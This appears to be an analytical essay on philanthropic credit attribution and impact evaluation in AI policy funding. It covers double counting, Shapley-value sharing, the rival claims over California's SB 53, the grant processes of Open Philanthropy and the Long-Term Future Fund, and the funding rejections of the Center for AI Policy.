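Double counting is most common between a funder and the groups it pays. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) lists two housing reforms, City of Yes in New York and SB 79 in California, among the funder's biggest wins, and says that its grantees "led the charge" on them. The grantees can list the same reforms in their own reports. Both may be right, since the work required both money and groups that could spend it well, but a donor who adds the reports together counts the same reforms twice. The letter is more careful about a malaria vaccine whose late-stage trials the funder supported. A footnote gives far more of the credit to one of the vaccine's inventors, who now works for Coefficient Giving.

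Double counting also makes results look cheaper than they were. In one of Sempere's examples, saving a life takes a charity, a research organisation that recommends it, a writer who popularises the idea and a donor. If each spends $5,000, each can claim to have saved a life for $5,000, although saving it cost $20,000 in total. Anyone who claims the full result should also count the full cost.

When donors each claim their counterfactual impact, the claims can add up to more or less than they achieved together. Suppose a charity spends $1 million on bed nets, and this persuades a foundation to add $400,000 that it would otherwise have spent on something half as useful. The charity can claim $1.2 million worth of nets and the foundation $400,000, which is $200,000 more than they bought together. Displacement has the opposite effect. If the charity's $1 million replaces $500,000 that a government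 would have spent on nets, and the government spends its money on something half as useful, the total benefit is worth $1.25 million of nets. The charity's counterfactual impact is $750,000 and the government's is $250,000, which is $250,000 less than the total.

Donors who foresee displacement have a reason to hide their plans. GiveWell described such a case in 2014 (figures rounded). It thought that SCI, a charity that treats parasitic worms, could use about $6 million well. A donor who thought SCI could use $8 million told GiveWell they planned to give $1 million. If GiveWell took the gift into account, it would recommend that its other donors give $1 million less, and SCI would still end up with $6 million. If the donor said nothing until the end of the giving season, SCI would get $7 million. By disclosing the plan, the donor would in effect fund whatever GiveWell's other donors supported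 instead.

One solution borrows from the Shapley value. Each party keeps credit for what it could have achieved alone, and each gets half of the gain from cooperating. That gain is large if the donor would have had no idea where to give without GiveWell's research, and small if the research only changed the donor's mind a little. The calculation requires each side to disclose what it would otherwise have done, which the donor had a reason to conceal. An individual who gives to an AI policy group that a large funder was about to support is in the same position.

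Manheim thinks the habit of protecting one's own counterfactual impact makes such problems worse. GiveWell, for example, rates a grant lower if big health funders would spend less in response. Manheim would prefer funders with shared goals to work out together how to do the most good. GiveWell still needs to know whether a grant will displace other funders' money, though, because without such an agreement a grant that does may achieve little.

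### Rival claims about SB 53

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Many of those involved in the law have described their part in it, and all of them have an interest in how its history is told.

SB 53 had three sponsors, California's term for outside groups that back a bill: Encode AI, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project. Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53, Demonstrating Government Action to Make AI Safe* (2025) describes a multi-year campaign led by the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, and the three sponsors. In July, Encode AI (2025) wrote that the new provisions drew on the advice of Newsom's expert working group and turned the companies' voluntary commitments into law. These accounts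 are compatible because leading the campaign for a bill doesn't require originating its content.

Newsom's claim to credit also extends to the law's content. According to the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the law builds on a report he called for. In the same announcement, Senator Scott Wiener thanked him for convening the working group and for "working with us to refine the legislation". The group's leaders claimed less, writing that the law "moves us towards" the principles in their report. According to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Wiener's office, the report endorsed no particular bill.

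But Newsom convened the group after vetoing SB 1047, a stricter bill that Senator Scott Wiener had carried in 2024. Without that bill there would have been no veto, and probably no report, so the people behind SB 1047 can claim part of the credit Newsom claims. They include the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which Wiener's office named as a sponsor of SB 1047 but which did not sponsor SB 53. An evaluator who starts in January 2025 will leave the fund out. And anyone who thinks SB 1047 was the better bill may see Newsom's overall effect as negative, even though SB 53 needed his signature.

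Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill on 8 September, three days after its last major amendments. The endorsement cannot have shaped that text, though private conversations might have, and it may have made the bill easier to sign. OpenAI did not endorse the bill but welcomed the result (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic also said that the bill would "formalize practices" that Anthropic and other leading companies already follow, which limits the credit everyone else can claim. For those practices, the law mainly stops companies from abandoning them under competitive pressure, which is the argument Anthropic itself made for the bill.

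Some of the best evidence of influence comes from the legislature and concerns the bill's opponents. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed changes made "to address opposition concerns". Legislators dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. The list does not show which opponent secured which change, or whether the governor's office wanted the same ones. If Newsom would have vetoed the stronger version, the cuts also helped the bill become law. The loss of the audits may partly be a delay, because Newsom has since signed SB 813. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, describes that bill as a framework for independent assessments.

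No single senator's vote was decisive. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records a final Senate vote of 29 to 8, and 21 votes are a majority of the 40 members. The sponsors' share of the credit is less clear. Suppose the law is worth 90, Wiener and Newsom were both necessary, and only they and the sponsors count. The sponsors' Shapley values then depend on how replaceable they were.

| Assumption | Each sponsor | Wiener | Newsom |
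|---|---|---|---|
| All three sponsors were necessary | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| The sponsors were one necessary team, sharing its credit equally | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| Any one sponsor would have been enough | 3 | 40.5 | 40.5 |
| Wiener would have succeeded without sponsors | 0 | 45 | 45 |

All the public claims are compatible with every row. The first row is the least likely, because Wiener got SB 1047 through the legislature with a partly different set of sponsors. In the last two rows, each sponsor's counterfactual impact on the bill's passage is zero.

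A sponsor could make a stronger claim about a particular provision. Economic Security California Action emphasises CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster. If the group brought that idea to Wiener, it may deserve most of the credit for the provision, even if others could have replaced it in the campaign. But CalCompute was already in SB 1047, so evidence that the group proposed it would have to come from 2024 or earlier. The provision also does less than the group's statement suggests. According to the committee's analysis, SB 53 only sets up a consortium to design the cluster, and only once the legislature provides the money.

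## How funders decide which policy work to support

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, calls its approach hits-based giving. It funds many projects that will probably fail, hoping that a few will succeed greatly. It originally expected to review each grant in depth and publish the results. In *An Update to How We're Thinking About Grant Check-Ins*, Davis (2018) explained why it had dropped that plan. If a grant was always a long shot, its failure is weak evidence of whether the funder was right to make it.

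Open Philanthropy staff would phone each grantee about every six months and record "updates", "lessons" and "impact". Updates raise or lower expectations of what the grant will achieve, lessons change the staff's view of how to give, and impact means a major milestone that they are reasonably confident did good. A grant to a panel on biodefence counted only as an update, although Open Philanthropy believed that the panel's report had influenced the 2016 defence authorisation act. Campaigns against battery cages for hens counted as impact. Open Philanthropy had provided about $3 million, most of the campaigns' funding, and more than 200 American companies had pledged to stop buying eggs from caged hens. But Davis noted that much or all of this success may have been inevitable after the first pledges, which came before the grants. Policy and advocacy grantees had only rarely succeeded or failed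 clearly, which is unsurprising if the counterfactual was that doubtful in one of the funder's clearest cases.

Davis is right about single grants, but a funder can still learn from many long shots taken together. If staff give each of 50 independent grants a 10% chance of success, they should expect about five successes, with only a 0.5% chance of none. Open Philanthropy's staff were supposed to score their earlier predictions when considering a renewal, so they would have the data for this test. Outsiders lack that data because the funder decided to publish mainly when a lesson or an impact was unusually clear, and such cases are unrepresentative.

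### Grants that might do harm

Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020) opens with the Nunn-Lugar Act as an example of how much policy work might achieve. In AI, however, the funder often could not tell whether achieving a goal would be good or bad. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or move AI development to countries with lower safety standards. Faster progress might make politics less zero-sum, or leave too little time for safety work.

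A footnote shows how much this sign uncertainty matters. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 60% chance of achieving nothing and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit:

0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, or $25,000 per unit

Now suppose that the chance of achieving nothing is 40%, and that there is a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm:

0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × (−100) + 0.4 × 100 = 20 units, or $50,000 per unit

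If a grant is twice as likely to do good as to do an equal amount of harm, each unit of net benefit costs twice as much as it would without the risk of harm. A hits-based funder can therefore tolerate many grants that achieve nothing, but far fewer that do damage.

Whether the second grant is worth making depends on the funder's bar, the most it will pay for a unit of benefit. With a bar of $40,000, this grant would pass only if the chance of harm were 15% or less, and hardly anyone can make such a precise estimate of the chance that an AI law will backfire. In 2020 Open Philanthropy had no settled bar for this part of its giving and no fixed list of policy goals it considered beneficial.

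Open Philanthropy mostly paid for research into which goals would help, for training and careers, and for advice to governments, along with some advocacy for goals it had come to favour. The 37 grants it listed went mainly to universities, think tanks and research groups. These grants could still do harm rather than good, since the recipient of a scholarship, for example, chooses which goals to pursue. The list also includes a 2017 grant to OpenAI. Whether that grant did good depends partly on whether faster AI progress does good, which is one of the questions Open Philanthropy could not answer.

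### People and institutions, not AI laws

In March 2026 the funder's claims still followed this pattern. Coefficient Giving's annual letter lists the two housing reforms among its wins, but no AI law. The chief executive, Alexander Berger, writes instead that the funder "jumpstarted the field" by supporting researchers and organisations from 2015 on.

Berger's main example is MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers. It was a side project run by a few students when it received its first grant, of $250,000, in 2019. Its first cohort had five fellows. It now takes around 100 at a time and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Berger discloses that his wife works there. MATS accepts only 4–7% of applicants, so the 80% figure has the same weakness as GovAI's. The claim about the first grant is stronger, because few other philanthropists were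 interested in AI safety then.

The list includes no AI laws, so outsiders have no specific claim about AI legislation to check. The omission doesn't prove that Coefficient Giving's grantees had no influence on any such law. AI policy is a younger field than housing policy, and a funder may prefer not to advertise its part in a contested law.

Berger also distinguishes between marginal and inframarginal grants. A marginal grant only just clears the funder's bar, so the money would do almost as much good elsewhere. An inframarginal grant is far above the bar. If the bar is $25,000 per unit, $1 million spent on a marginal grant buys 40 units, but the next-best use of the money would buy about as many, so choosing that grant adds almost nothing. An inframarginal grant that produces 200 units for the same $1 million adds about 160.

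Berger writes that many of the funder's best grants were "deeply inframarginal", because staff first had to recruit a founder or in effect create the organisation. That work takes far more staff time than comparing applications. A funder that does it can also come to think it has all the answers and treat grantees almost as subcontractors, which Berger calls the "strategic funder" trap. A funder that thinks in marginal terms is less likely to do this, because it will support any strategy that clears its funding bar.

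Marginal reasoning is less comforting for applicants near the bar. The funder expects to lose little by refusing them, so it has little reason to spend time checking that the refusal is right or explaining it.

### Scores at the Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which made hundreds of small grants, had a simpler system. The fund explained in August 2023 that one manager investigated each application and scored it from −5 to +5. Other managers could add scores, and the fund approved the application if the average was above a threshold. The threshold was 2.0 until November 2022, then 2.5, and had risen to 2.9 by August 2023 because money was short. An application that averaged 2.7 would have been approved in June 2023 but rejected two months later. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, who ran the fund, later reported that the threshold had fallen back to about its early 2023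 level.

Managers were mainly judging whether an application would clear the threshold, and they scored less carefully when the answer was obvious. The scores were therefore not estimates of cost-effectiveness, and a project with a score of 4 was not necessarily twice as good as one with a score of 2.

Averaging also fits badly with hits-based giving. A project scored 3, 3 and 3 averages 3.0 and passes a threshold of 2.9, while one scored 5, 1 and 1 averages 2.3 and fails, even though the second may be more likely to be a hit. The managers knew this, and Zhang and colleagues describe a general policy of leaning towards funding when one manager was very excited and the others were neutral. In one case, the managers voted to fund a $99,330 grant for websites and other shared infrastructure even though two of those who had examined it closely were not convinced.

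In practice there were often few assessments to average, because only one manager looked at most applications, with the chair as a second check, according to the departing chair's *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023). Applications had risen from 211 in 2020 to 878 in the year to March 2023, and most managers spent no more than ten hours a week on them. A former manager commented that people this short of time relied heavily on personal networks, so applicants they already knew were much more likely to get money. If so, the system would have disadvantaged experienced political staff from outside the EA community, whom a policy funder might particularly want to support.

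### How the grantees did

The best public check on the fund's choices is old and covers only 23 grants. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) searched for public information on these grants at least two years after the fund made them.

| Outcome | Grants | Share of money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | 22% |
| As successful as expected | 5 | 18% |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | 10% |
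| Not successful | 3 | 13% |
| Very little information | 6 | 36% |

Sempere describes this as a success rate of 30 to 40%. Grants that at least met expectations made up 48% of the grants and received about 40% of the money. If all six grants with unknown outcomes succeeded, the 48% would rise to 74%. Sempere also left out five grants because of conflicts of interest, and later learned that some grantees who seemed to have produced nothing had done work that was unpublished or hard to find.

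Sempere suggests that the result may mean the fund was taking about the right amount of risk, but the success rate alone cannot show this. Under hits-based giving, a fund with a 10% success rate can outperform one with 50% if its successes are large enough. The review did not measure the size of the successes or estimate what would have happened without the grants. One successful grant went to a maker of AI safety videos, whose average views had grown from about 20,000 to 107,000. Sempere notes that the grant's value depends on whether the videos lead to more researchers, more donors or some wider change, which is still unknown.

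Later reviews looked mainly at process. The chair stopped requiring detailed public reports on grants because managers were overwhelmed, and accepted that donors would learn less. Giving What We Can's *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* recommended the fund and approved of its basic selection process, but found that the fund needed to record more of its reasoning and record it better. Each evaluation took about ten researcher-days, including planning and communication.

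The changing threshold would have allowed a better test. A researcher could compare applicants who scored about 2.7 when the bar was 2.5 with applicants who got the same score when it was 2.9, much as the referendum study used close votes. The scores were most precise in this range. The sample might be small, and the researcher would learn more about applicants' careers than about policy, but the comparison would include people the fund had turned down.

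In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the fund's leader attributes its track record mostly to the judgement of particular people, which is why the new team has a new name. EA Funds promises that the Transformative AI Fund will publish quarterly reports with breakdowns of its grants, an assessment of impact and explanations of representative decisions. The first is due by the end of 2026. Confidential grants will appear only in the totals. Giving What We Can plans to evaluate the fund in early 2027, when there will be decisions to examine but few grants will have had time to affect policy.

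### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), founded in 2023, lobbied the US Congress for strict AI safety laws, including licences for the most advanced systems. In 2025 its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, appealed for donations on the EA Forum, writing that CAIP would have to shut down unless it raised more money within 30 days. It could not raise the money, so it ceased most of its work as of June 2025 and laid off most of its staff. CAIP said restarting would cost about $150,000 a month for at least six months.

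Green-Lowe then published CAIP's rejection letters from funders. Open Philanthropy praised CAIP's policy ideas but wrote that its counterfactual impact fell short of an especially high bar. The bar was high because CAIP was a 501(c)(4), an American non-profit that can lobby freely but whose donors get no tax deduction, so money for such groups is scarce. Open Philanthropy also doubted CAIP's political skill. It thought CAIP's lobbying record was better than it had first believed, but still not good enough. Longview wrote that it knew of more promising policy groups than its donors could support. The LTFF sent a standard rejection.

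None of the letters contained a score or a benchmark. Green-Lowe argued that funders were relying on intuition, and that their staff, who mostly came from research, were likely to favour research over advocacy. He had spent five years running grant competitions for homelessness services, in which independent judges awarded points under a published scheme. For example, a housing programme could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had promised. He wanted AI funders to publish similar criteria and weights, and to explain in writing whenever they overrode the result. He estimated that Open Philanthropy could spend $600,000 a year on this and use no more than 5% of a normal overhead budget.

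For advocacy groups, he suggested counting meetings with politicians, events that politicians attend, favourable press mentions, endorsements quoted in congressional press releases, and edits to bills, weighted by importance. By these measures, CAIP had some results. A former employee reports more than 400 meetings with congressional staff in two years, about a dozen endorsements of bills, three of which the sponsors' offices quoted, and three edits that offices accepted into draft legislation.

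Meetings are outputs, and endorsements and edits are evidence of take-up. Only the edits come close to a policy outcome, and they matter only if the bills pass with the edits intact. Suppose each edit had a 5% chance of becoming law, and there was a 50% chance that nobody else would have proposed it. Three edits would then be worth an expected 0.075 of an enacted change. If CAIP had spent $2 million and achieved nothing else, the cost would be about $27 million per enacted change. These probabilities are invented, and CAIP was also building relationships for later. But a points scheme that rewarded CAIP for three edits would hide the assumptions that matter most.

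Green-Lowe reports that one major donor tried to estimate counterfactual impact by asking how much good a group's laws would do and how close they came to passing. Green-Lowe thought this should favour CAIP, whose proposals were unlikely to pass but would do a great deal of good if they did. But a group's counterfactual impact is the value of the law multiplied by how much the group changed its chances of passing. Suppose one group raises the chance of a law worth 1,000 units from 0.9% to 1%, and another raises the chance of a law worth 50 units from 5% to 10%. The first law has the higher expected value, 10 units against 5, but the first group's impact is only 1 unit, while the second group's is 2.5.

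### Gaming and hidden information

One grantmaker told Green-Lowe that published targets would invite gaming, since a group judged on meetings could arrange hundreds of pointless ones with junior staff. Green-Lowe answered that funders could also score the quality of meetings, and that restaurants rarely cheat on hygiene checklists because the easiest way to look clean is to be clean. The comparison is weak because funders can't see most meetings the way an inspector can see a floor, and a meeting, unlike a clean floor, is worth having only if it changes something. Politicians' staff would have to provide the quality scores, and people like them gave respectable influence ratings to a group that did not exist.

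Much of what matters about an advocacy group is hard to see from outside. One commenter's examples were whether it offends people, whether it takes attention away from better groups, and whether its proposals are realistic. People in Washington may tell a funder these things only in confidence. Funders also have reason to be cautious because a group's work could do more harm than good. For example, clumsy lobbying can turn an issue into a partisan fight, which CAIP tried to avoid by working with both parties.

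A small donor might therefore treat several refusals as a warning. The donor's money would at least not have displaced a large funder's, because none was about to step in. But the refusals were less independent than they looked. One adviser to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had supported CAIP before, wrote that they had mainly deferred to people in Washington. An LTFF manager told Green-Lowe that he knew too little about CAIP to have a strong view. Green-Lowe said he would probably have accepted specific criticisms if anyone had offered them.

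### Counting micro-dooms

An LTFF manager suggested to Green-Lowe that funders compare projects by the "micro-dooms" they avert per dollar. One micro-doom is a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, so a project that lowers the risk by 0.01 percentage points averts 100. The unit would put research, lobbying and public communication on the same scale. None of the funders gave CAIP such a figure, and the manager later concluded that micro-dooms were so hard to estimate correctly that grantmakers mostly had to rely on their best qualitative judgement.

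For example, if a group that costs $2 million has a 1% chance of causing a law that lowers the risk by one percentage point, it averts 100 micro-dooms at $20,000 each. If the chance and the reduction are both a tenth as large, it averts one micro-doom for $2 million. Few people could rule out either estimate, and neither accounts for the chance that the law does harm.

Green-Lowe replied that if funders cannot estimate even the order of magnitude, they don't know enough to choose between individual grants, and might as well fund every plausible project in the best category, which he believed was advocacy. But a funder can choose between two groups that lobby for the same law without knowing how much the law would reduce the risk, because that figure is the same for both. The funder only needs to judge which group is more likely to get the law passed. Green-Lowe's objection is stronger when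 a funder chooses between lobbying and research. The unknowns don't cancel out in that case, so a preference for research needs some reason beyond the difficulty of measuring advocacy.

### Which side the evidence supports

The funders had turned Green-Lowe down, and they have their own reasons to defend their decisions. The letters show that CAIP received little explanation and no figures, but not that funders had no written criteria. Open Philanthropy had published six considerations, including track record and cost-effectiveness, but without weights. The LTFF had a numerical score, but no rules for arriving at it. One LTFF manager was wrong to say that no functioning fund in the world has formal criteria, since Green-Lowe lists several foundations that publish scoring schemes.

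Nobody has shown that such scoring schemes would pick better AI policy grants. Green-Lowe himself argues that grantmakers in this field get too little feedback to learn which grants worked. If so, they also lack the evidence to decide how many points a meeting or a bill edit should earn, whereas homelessness funders can at least count the people housed.

It is also unclear from the letters whether refusing to fund CAIP was a mistake. Its former employee writes that nobody really knows what impact it had, and that it hired too quickly and lost two founding staff members early. Several people familiar with the funders told him that such problems mattered more than any general reluctance to fund advocacy.

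Funders could make their refusals easier to check by recording numerical predictions for the strongest applicants they turn down. They could do this without publishing a points scheme or revealing confidential sources. Longview says its recommendations to donors include such predictions. A funder turning down CAIP might have written in 2025 that there was a 5% chance of any of the three edits becoming law by the end of 2027. That prediction could be checked even though CAIP has closed.
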